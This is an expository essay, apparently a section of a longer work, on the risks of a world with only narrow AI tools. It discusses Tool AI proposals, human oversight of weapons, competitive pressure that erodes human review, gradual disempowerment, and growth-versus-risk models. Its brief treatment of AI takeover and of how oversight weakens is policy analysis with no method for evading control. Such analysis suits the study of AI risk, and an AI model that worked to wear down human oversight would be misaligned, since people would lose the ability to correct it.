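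Sometimes the result is worse for everyone. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes.

A navigation app then starts sending people down a back street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes 40 minutes at worst, so each driver does better by avoiding the wide roads. Soon all 4,000 use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, mentions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people often accuse Google Maps and Waze of causing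 it, especially in Los Angeles. These accusations don't prove that the apps cause it, but the arithmetic shows that they could, even if every driver is free to ignore them.

A society can collectively control a technology when someone has authority over all its users. A city can close the back street. In 2008, before genetic tests were common, the United States barred health insurers from using their results to set premiums, although the law does not cover life insurance. Stock exchanges halt trading after sudden price movements because a regulator made them all do so. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that rival states have no such regulator and would have to agree on limits themselves. The control premise is therefore weaker within a well-governed country than between countries.

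### Proposals to keep AI a tool

Some of the people most worried about general AI recommend building tools instead. According to Sytsma's summary, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that controllable tools could bring great advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risk of general AI. Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist and co-founder of the institute, makes the case at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

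Aguirre describes general AI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Tool AI* may have one or two of these properties but never all three at a high level. This definition allows systems that the tool-only world does not, such as a very capable general system that only answers questions. Aguirre also expects systems with two of the properties to require major efforts to manage.

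Aguirre argues that meaningful control requires people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves. If a system has some autonomy, its makers must also guarantee limits on what it can do, by stating the probability of failure and giving a good reason to believe that figure. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI provers will do the same for much larger ones.

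These guarantees would strengthen user and organisational control but do little for collective control, because a proof that the materials group can shut down its crystal-searching tool would not change how the crystal affects another country's submarines.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by giving up general AI. Some of the most capable systems, such as AlphaFold, are narrow. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's general model GPT-4. Cures for many diseases would come later, which Aguirre considers a real loss, but they would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society.

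Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people could manage such powerful tools. The tools would arrive suddenly, leaving society little time to adapt, and Aguirre discusses four kinds of danger: criminals who gain expert abilities, machines that impersonate people, job losses, and personalised manipulation. Job losses and manipulation can happen without anyone breaking the law. Aguirre also suggests stricter regulation for a system with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it is narrow and passive. So even a leading advocate of tool AI accepts much of the lag premise. Aguirre disagrees with the pessimists about how severe these dangers are, and thinks they can be governed like those of other powerful technologies.

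### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the most detailed picture of advanced AI without a single dominant machine. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that AI will grow as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating, designing circuits or helping to develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything general AI could do, at a superhuman level, though none would have broad goals of its own.

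This is close to the tool-only world in its early stages but not in its final form. A thousand narrow services could together cover most human work. People would still have to direct every service for the world to remain tool-only.

Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor AI development without taking part in every step of basic research, so oversight need not slow research much. Access to good AI services would also reduce the incentive to build general AI agents, and these services could help detect and contain dangerous agents.

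But Drexler also warns that the model "brings ample risks". People could use AI services to build dangerous agents or to attack others. Services might combine into a system that behaves like an agent nobody designed. Some services would please the people they harm, as addictive games do. Most relevant here, Drexler observes that "one person's service may be another person's threat", whether to a business, a job, privacy or military security. If nobody is acting maliciously, those who cause the disruption and those who suffer from it may all have legitimate interests, and engineers cannot settle such a conflict by making the service more reliable.

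Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a world of AI services would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that many tasks do not divide neatly into parts, and that firms would merge services that need similar abilities. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the firm has no reason to keep the executive. Even so, Ngo considers superintelligent services significantly less likely than superintelligent agents to cause an existential catastrophe.

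### What human direction prevents

The clearest gain is that AI cannot take over, because narrow tools that act only on tasks people set cannot pursue power for themselves. This may outweigh everything else in the comparison for anyone who thinks a takeover by general AI is the greatest danger of the century.

People can also notice problems that a machine's designers did not foresee. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Scharre recounts the episode in an interview with 80,000 Hours and doubts that an automated system would have departed from its instructions in this way. He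 adds that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means.

Human control also makes it easier to hold people accountable. If a person chose a tool's task and approved the result, a court knows whom to question, which gives users a reason to be careful. This works well when a hospital relies on a bad prediction, but less well in the flood insurance example, where every firm could truthfully say that its prices were accurate and that it had no real choice.

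Human control adds less reversibility than it appears to. People can stop a tool, but, as with the submarine sensor, they cannot unlearn what it has already helped them find, and the most serious harms in this scenario come from those discoveries.

### Control of nuclear weapons

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons more strictly than almost any other technology, and as far as anyone knows, there has never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. By the standards of user control and organisational control, this is a remarkable success. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and governments had deliberately built up about 70,000 warheads by 1986. The two superpowers each decided the size of their own arsenal, but they could limit the combined total only by negotiating.

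The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, often called the dead hand, to allow nuclear retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that weaker states losing ground might want something similar. By most accounts, officers in a deep bunker would still have made the final decision, so the system is only a partial exception to the claim that people have always controlled nuclear weapons.

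Governments have since promised to keep people in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and an agreement on the same subject between presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in late 2024. These commitments are worth having, as Petrov's case shows, but they do not give the person deciding more time. Petrov had only minutes because missiles fly fast and each side feared losing its own before it could use them.

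People can become more dangerous even while they remain in control. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists ways a state might respond if it fears a disarming attack, and only automated launch takes the decision away from people. Putting forces on higher alert gives people less time to decide, and giving field commanders advance authority to launch increases the number of people who can make the decision.

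### Competition and the time for review

Human review takes time, so a competitor that skips it can act faster. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised this problem in May 2016 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad", while American machines were still only helping people. Scharre describes this as a *security dilemma*, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Wars could become faster and harder to stop without any state gaining an advantage.

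*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how automation in warfare could lead to more automation. Faster machines speed up combat, so commanders need machines to keep up, which speeds up combat further. If several countries also retaliate automatically, a false alarm could grow into a war before anyone intervenes.

Human review of military targets can lose its value even if an army keeps it. An officer who checks 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If better tools raise the number to 120, the officer has four minutes for each, and at 1,200, only 24 seconds. The officer could still reject any target, so the army could truthfully report that a person approves every strike.

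Gwern describes a similar decline in several fields. People who rarely need a skill lose it, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app, and then cannot judge the machine's advice. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading some of them to approve decisions without checking them. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people become useless sooner there than in war or government, but the example shows why a competitor might want to remove them.

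Organisations in a hurry can skip safety checks even when no AI is involved. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came largely from a funding deadline, so rivalry is not the only reason organisations skip checks.

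There are also reasons to expect people to keep important decisions. Scharre says that American officers generally want humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it for weapons in general. He also says that armed forces tend to be conservative about new ways of fighting. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, but automation has not taken over the rest of naval warfare. Drexler argues that competition favours giving machines fast tactical decisions, such as steering a missile, but gives little reason to hand over strategic ones. A machine that can make an excellent strategic decision can also recommend it to a leader, who usually has time to consider it.

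This distinction is sensible for most decisions about war, which take days or months. It fails when a strategic decision must be made as quickly as a tactical one, as when missiles will arrive within 30 minutes. New weapons could create more such decisions. Work's remark therefore supports the limited claim that competition is likely to erode human control first where speed decides who wins, and much more slowly elsewhere.

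### The reward for leaving the tool-only world

Competition could also end the tool-only world. By 2017 Gwern was arguing that AI tools would give way to agents, which act on their own. One of his two reasons is economic. People who stay in a process limit its speed however fast their tools are, and replacing them removes that limit. Gwern thinks no high-speed trading firm could put many people in its loops and stay profitable. Having so few people involved also makes failures like Knight Capital's hard to stop.

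The other reason is that an agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, so it may become more intelligent than a system that passively receives data. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should do nothing. It also compares only performance, and a buyer may prefer a slightly worse system that is easier to trust. Recent language models gained much of their ability by predicting text in fixed collections, which did not require them to act. But the economic argument has held up well, since companies now sell agents on a large scale. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, attributes this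 to ordinary business sense, since users want agents.

The reward could be large, since Sytsma's simulation produced a gap of 3.8 percentage points of growth a year. Governments would also have a military motive, because a rival with general AI might gain power fast enough to meet Powell's condition for war. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

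Aguirre wants governments to resist the pressure with legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The limits should be easier to enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

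The danger of a tool-only world would therefore depend partly on how it came about. If AI stayed narrow because researchers could not make it general, that would be no evidence that institutions had improved. But if governments had agreed to keep it narrow and enforced the agreement despite such strong incentives to break it, they would already have more collective control than they have today. The same inspectors and treaties might also help them manage submarine sensors. The argument that tools alone would still be dangerous is therefore strongest if AI stayed narrow without any agreement.

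### Who directs the tools

Humans can control a technology without everyone having a say in how it is used. Torreggiani and colleagues recall that industrialists in the steam age argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. Boilers were under human direction, but the benefits went to those who moved first, and much of the harm fell on people with little influence over the decision.

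Tools can also reduce the number of people a ruler needs, which leaves fewer people with the chance to hold back from using force. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of about 16 million. If tools had let each officer do the work of 50, fewer than 2,000 would have been enough. That October, commanders in Leipzig held back their forces from a march of about 70,000 protesters, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

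If a dictator used the tools, perfect user control would make things worse, because the tools would always do what the dictator wanted. An unreliable surveillance tool might miss some dissidents.

### Gradual disempowerment when people are still needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without any machine seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these institutions no longer have to serve human interests. Votes and consumer choices would also count for less, because people would have less money and less power to resist.

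Each part of society would put pressure on the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby for weaker rules. If the state supported the unemployed with taxes on AI, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator specified. They conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

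Much of this does not apply to the tool-only world. Earlier technologies automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through the spread of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue that AI is different because it could replace human thought in nearly every role. Narrow tools under human direction would not do that, so people would remain necessary and keep some bargaining power.

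But a society can depend on some people's work without depending on most people's. The paper mentions *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They need less tax from their citizens, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so ordinary people have less influence, even though people still run the oil wells and the government. If a country earned most of its income from a few highly automated industries, ordinary people could lose influence in the same way without general AI.

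Many narrow tools might also have the combined effect of a general one. If an economy consists of 10,000 kinds of task and each tool does a different ten, 900 tools cover 90% of the kinds. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much. Aguirre concludes that tools would bring the productivity gains without the collapse. However, a chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by a similar model, shows wages collapsing before automation is complete. Whether a tool-only world avoids the collapse depends on how much work the tools do in total, and limiting each tool does not limit that total.

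The mechanism is therefore weaker in the tool-only world. Rulers and owners might need far fewer people, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and could refuse. Domination by a small group of people, a familiar danger, is more likely than people as a whole losing control.

### Four worlds compared

The table below compares the tool-only world with three others. "Reduced", "kept" and "worsened" are relative to the tool-only world. The entries are judgements based on the arguments so far.

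| Risk | Fast change, tools (the tool-only world) | Slow change, tools | Slow change, general AI | Fast change, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems act against human wishes | Removed by assumption | Also removed | Added, with time to correct mistakes | Added, with little time |
| Laws and oversight fall behind | Present | Reduced | Reduced | Worsened, unless institutions speed up too |
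| Workers lose jobs faster than they can adjust | Present | Reduced | Slower, but may reach most work | Worsened |
| Military power shifts abruptly | Present | Reduced | Reduced, unless one country gains a lasting lead | Worsened |
| Rulers and firms need fewer people | Present in a weaker form | Kept | Worsened | Worsened |
| Criminals misuse new technology | Present | Kept, with more time for defences | Kept or worsened | Worsened |
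| Technologies do harm at any speed, as fossil fuels do | Present | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The speed of technological change depends partly on the kind of AI, although the table lists them as separate choices. Research that people direct can go only as fast as they can direct it, and general AI could remove that limit. Keeping AI a tool would therefore slow technological change as well as prevent takeover, and the slower pace may protect society more than any individual's power to reject a tool's output. It would protect less well against a sudden advance in a single field, such as submarine detection, where most of the work is calculation.

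General AI might have an advantage over tools in helping institutions adapt. It could draft regulations, test them in simulations, work out treaties that suit several rivals, and help inspectors verify compliance. With such help, governments might deal with problems that would overwhelm people who had only narrow tools. Aguirre thinks tools can provide much of this help too.

The tools would have to shorten governments' response times a great deal to make up for the extra speed. If technology advanced three times faster, tools that halved a five-year response would still leave the rules behind by seven and a half years of change at the old pace. If general AI made technology advance ten times faster, governments would have to respond in nine months to keep the gap the same. They could hardly do that while people still did all the deliberating, so they would have to let AI make some of the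 decisions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that AI might make more rational decisions than people, at least in military matters, but warns that systems short of superintelligence could miss things people grasp intuitively and could be manipulated by adversaries. It quotes James Johnson, who adds that training on human data would build the biases of states and designers into weapons. A government that relied on general AI to keep up could therefore lose the protection against machine error that it had when people directed every tool.

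## Whether the harm could be lasting, and whether slower is safer

Most of the harms described so far would eventually end. Legislators replace outdated rules, displaced workers retire, and navies build quieter submarines. The case for slowing technology down depends partly on whether some of the harm could be permanent.

### Three degrees of severity

In a *painful transition*, many people suffer, but society recovers and ends up about as well off as it would have been otherwise. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. A *lasting loss* is damage that continues for generations with no clear end, such as an entrenched tyranny or the ruin of a country's courts and elections. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects.

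A tyranny that covered the whole world and could never fall would be an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains". The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* compares it to extinction, because no rival or rebel would be left to end it. Narrow tools could make a tyranny last longer by letting it rule with fewer officers, but those who remained could still refuse orders or fight over the succession. Other countries would have such tools too. Without general AI, a tyranny that lasts for generations in one country therefore seems much more likely than a permanent worldwide one.

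### Whether smaller harms could add up to a collapse

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this a *decisive* catastrophe and distinguishes it from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined 2035. Fake videos spread propaganda, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. People stop trusting the news and public institutions, while deceptive financial products make markets fragile. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust keeps governments from organising a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

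The story is about advanced AI and includes networks of hijacked devices that act on their own, which the tool-only world excludes. Most of its events would still be possible without those networks. Separate narrow tools could fake the videos, monitor the citizens and design the financial products, and a person could direct the attack on the grids. That attack would be misuse, but a severe solar storm could black out the same grids without anyone causing it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by contrast, the accumulative danger depends on advanced AI. An AI that manages the economy may underestimate the mounting side effects of growth if its values became fixed before anyone recognised the danger.

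The argument is weakest at its last step, from a global crisis to a collapse that nobody can reverse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is so interconnected that trouble in one place spreads everywhere, as Covid did. This explains how a crisis spreads, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. During the Covid pandemic, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 but passed its earlier level the next year.

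In a simple model, more frequent crises leave a society much poorer and more fragile, but they don't cause collapse by themselves. Suppose each crisis destroys a fifth of a society's working capacity (its hospitals, power stations and offices), and in ten years the society regains half of whatever is missing. If crises come every ten years, capacity settles at about 83% of its full level just before each one. If they come three times as often, it settles at about 57%. Collapse would require a weakened society to recover more slowly or lose more in each crisis. Kasirzadeh expects feedback of this kind but does not estimate how strong it is, and proposes computer simulations to find out.

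### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A single invention might cause lasting harm that an accumulation of smaller harms could not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball because they were lucky rather than careful.

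According to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

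Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, now more than 1.2 billion, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no existential catastrophe ever happens.

This is the best argument that a tool-only world could suffer a catastrophe. It does not require general AI, and all of those conditions would remain if humans directed the tools. Some black balls would involve misuse or accident. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would use one. A technology could also carry a danger that its inventors overlook. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

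Other black balls would be structural. Bostrom imagines a scenario in which a technology makes missile submarines easy to track, nuclear weapons are easier to destroy from a distance, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Together, these conditions give each nuclear power a reason to strike first. Because the scenario needs all three, it supports the earlier conclusion that a submarine sensor alone would probably not make a disarming strike possible.

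Ordinary self-interest could also be enough to cause disaster. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

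Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that inventions do not arrive at random. A good mechanic knows which parts of a car tend to fail without studying every one, and researchers could likewise map which technologies lead to which, then avoid dangerous lines of development.

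Such a map would help, but some dangers are hard to recognise in advance. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out how implausible the Hiroshima bomb would have seemed beforehand. Two lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if someone brought them together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, said the bomb would never go off.

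Nielsen expects people to discover cheap, simple "recipes for ruin" one day if current institutions continue. Yet Nielsen would probably leave that problem to future generations if superintelligent AI were not approaching, because people have coped surprisingly well with the problems technology has created so far. This is somewhat reassuring about a world without general AI, but less so if technology in that world advances several times faster than it used to.

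The remedy might cause a lasting loss too. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require much more effective policing and global governance. In one version, everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, which would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that worldwide surveillance makes permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Ćirković adds that oppression can produce people who want to destroy civilisation. Bostrom does not recommend surveillance unconditionally. A defender in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the case for it is only about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable.

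If the urn does contain a black ball, slower research postpones the disaster without preventing it, unless people use the extra time to prepare.

### Risk per year and risk per step

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished risks that grow with time spent in a dangerous situation from risks that come with taking a particular step. Countries with nuclear arsenals might go to war in any year, even if nobody invents anything. The first test of an atomic bomb carried a risk that physicists had to take only once.

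Suppose people must take 100 technological steps to reach safety. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe along the way at three speeds.

| How the risk arises | One step a year (100 years) | Three steps a year (33 years) | Ten steps a year (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per year | 9.5% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% per step | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% per step, multiplied by the speed | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

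At a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century and 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, over a decade. If the risk comes from each step instead, as in the earlier example of 120 technologies, speed doesn't change the total unless haste makes each step more dangerous. If haste raises the risk of each step to 1%, the total over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Speed helps in the first row only if the risk ends after the last step. If a risk of 0.1% a year continued after the hundredth step, the total risk over a century would be 9.5% however quickly people took the steps.

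Real dangers combine risk that builds up over time with risk from each new step. Suppose there are 100 steps to take, existing weapons carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and each new step carries a risk of 0.1% times the number of steps per year. At one step a year, the total risk is about 18%. At three steps a year it rises to 28%. At one step every two years it is 22%, because people spend two centuries exposed to the old weapons instead of one. The safest speed in this example is one step a year.

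### Growth that pays for safety

The main economic argument for going faster starts from dangers that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it increases the danger for a while. In their basic model,

annual risk = *c* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

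Here *A* is the level of technology, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning dangerous products. The constant *c* sets the scale.

For illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set *α* at 1 and *β* at 2. If technology doubles and people take no precautions, the annual risk doubles. But if they keep their consumption where it was and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* falls to one half and the annual risk falls to 2 × (½)² = ½ of its original level.

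Whether they choose to do so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A rich society gains less from another car than a poor one does, and it has more to lose from being destroyed. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the best policy is to accept rising risk while society is poor, then spend more and more on safety. Annual risk rises and later falls towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a theory that pollution first grows with income and then shrinks. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. It also makes the future more valuable, so people have more reason to protect it now.

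In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, and skipping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

The model assumes that progress speeds up evenly, in protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, and that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much the first assumption matters with an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up. The acceleration makes an eventual catastrophe certain, where before people had a chance of surviving indefinitely. This example expresses the lag premise mathematically, so their result supports faster progress only if institutions speed up too.

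The model assumes a single planner, so it leaves out rivalry between states. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich countries become. This is a serious problem for the model when it is applied to war, because two rich countries can still face the commitment problem that Powell describes.

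Trammell and Aschenbrenner also examine risk per step. Without any policy response, they get the same three possibilities as in the table. With the best policy, they find that speed can reduce risk even if it makes each step more dangerous, because one precaution may cover many experiments at once. For example, testing sewage for new viruses protects people from ten laboratories just as well as from one. They acknowledge that their model exaggerates this effect, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The need for expert attention also grows with the number of experiments, because checking ten reports takes about ten times as long as checking one. The backlog of software flaws suggests that this attention is often the scarce resource.

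In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is good evidence against stopping technological progress, but weaker evidence for tripling its speed.

### How much risk growth is worth

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in the economist Charles Jones's 2016 model, growth is not harmful in itself but uses inventors who could have worked on safety. In one version, each new technology is like a turn at Russian roulette. Playing faster does not change the total risk, but stopping early avoids the remaining turns.

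*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) shows that a modest disagreement about how much people value extra wealth can lead to very different AI policies. In its model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society can switch it off at any time. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich if they survive but carries a 33% chance of extinction. If it falls faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, with about a 4% chance of extinction.

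Jones had general AI in mind. As Sytsma summarises the argument, growth stays limited and manageable if human labour remains a bottleneck, and becomes explosive if AI can replicate its own research effort. On this account, a world with only AI tools is the manageable case, which counts against the most alarming versions of rapid change without general AI.

### Slower adoption as a way to learn

Sytsma also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), who study technologies that raise productivity but might cause a disaster. They find that gradual adoption can be best because society learns about the risks as it goes. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

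Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, but its widespread use would have a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in irreversible damage. A small trial would reveal the danger in three years. Waiting for the result would cost $30 billion in delayed benefits and avoid an expected loss of $50 billion, so it would be worthwhile. If the danger took ten years to appear, waiting would cost $100 billion and would not be worthwhile.

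This argument works for drugs, chemicals and financial products, whose harms can appear while their use is still limited. It doesn't help much with a weapon whose main danger is that a rival will panic. A country also learns less by waiting if its competitors adopt the technology anyway, although it may learn from their mistakes.

Acemoglu and Lensman do not directly contradict the growth models. They ask how fast people should put a given technology to use, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mainly concerned with how fast technology advances. A society could develop technologies quickly and still be careful about adopting them, as societies already are with medicines.

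### What delay costs

Slower progress would also lead to more deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a vaccine could prevent half of those deaths, and slower research delayed it by five years, about 1.5 million people would die who might have lived. A general slowdown would delay many treatments. About 60 million people die each year, and if faster research prevented one death in 20, a ten-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths.

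A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths. A ten-year delay that caused 30 million deaths would therefore have to cut the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. People who also count the generations that would never be born after an extinction will accept a much smaller reduction. But most of the harms in the tool-only world are far less severe than extinction, and the number of lives that slower change might save in a war or a depression is as hard to estimate as the number that faster medicine would save. Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if a technology also lengthens their lives, because they are then weighing one chance of death against another.

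Keeping AI a tool, rather than building AI agents, is one way to slow technology down. Sytsma estimates that the safety and other benefits of avoiding agents would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the growth that agents would bring by 2045. The estimate assumes that the agents are safe, so it measures what people would give up if their fears turned out to be unfounded.

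Stopping technological progress permanently would be worse than slowing it down. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that it would leave people exposed forever to whatever dangers existed when progress stopped.

### Which harms slower change would reduce

Slower change would reduce some harms in this scenario and make others worse. The table applies the distinction between years, steps and speed to the main harms.

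| Harm | What the risk depends on | Likely effect of slower change |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Speed, above the rate at which workers leave anyway | Reduces the harm |
| Outdated laws and overloaded regulators | Speed | Reduces the harm if institutions use the time |
| War over a sudden shift in power | Size and speed of the shift | Reduces the risk unless leaders are very patient |
| A dangerous technology with no possible defence | The step of inventing it, then each year it exists | Postpones the harm |
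| A dangerous technology that a later one can counter | Years between the two | Raises the risk if both slow down equally |
| War with existing nuclear weapons | Years of exposure | Raises the risk if it delays better safeguards |
| Climate change | Total emissions | Mixed: slower growth emits less but delays clean energy |
| Tyranny that relies on surveillance | Invention of the tools, then years in power | Mostly postpones the harm |

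Because the effects differ, Bostrom favours *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium while funding earlier detection of epidemics. If a new weapon would arrive ten years before a defence against it, and each year in between carries a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 10%. Delaying only the weapon by five years, or bringing only the defence forward by five, cuts the risk to about 5%.

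Narrow tools might make this policy easier to carry out, because a government could restrict one kind of tool and leave the rest alone. But the government would have to know which searches were dangerous. A ban on research into submarine detection would not have stopped the materials group in the invented example, which was looking for a better hospital scanner.
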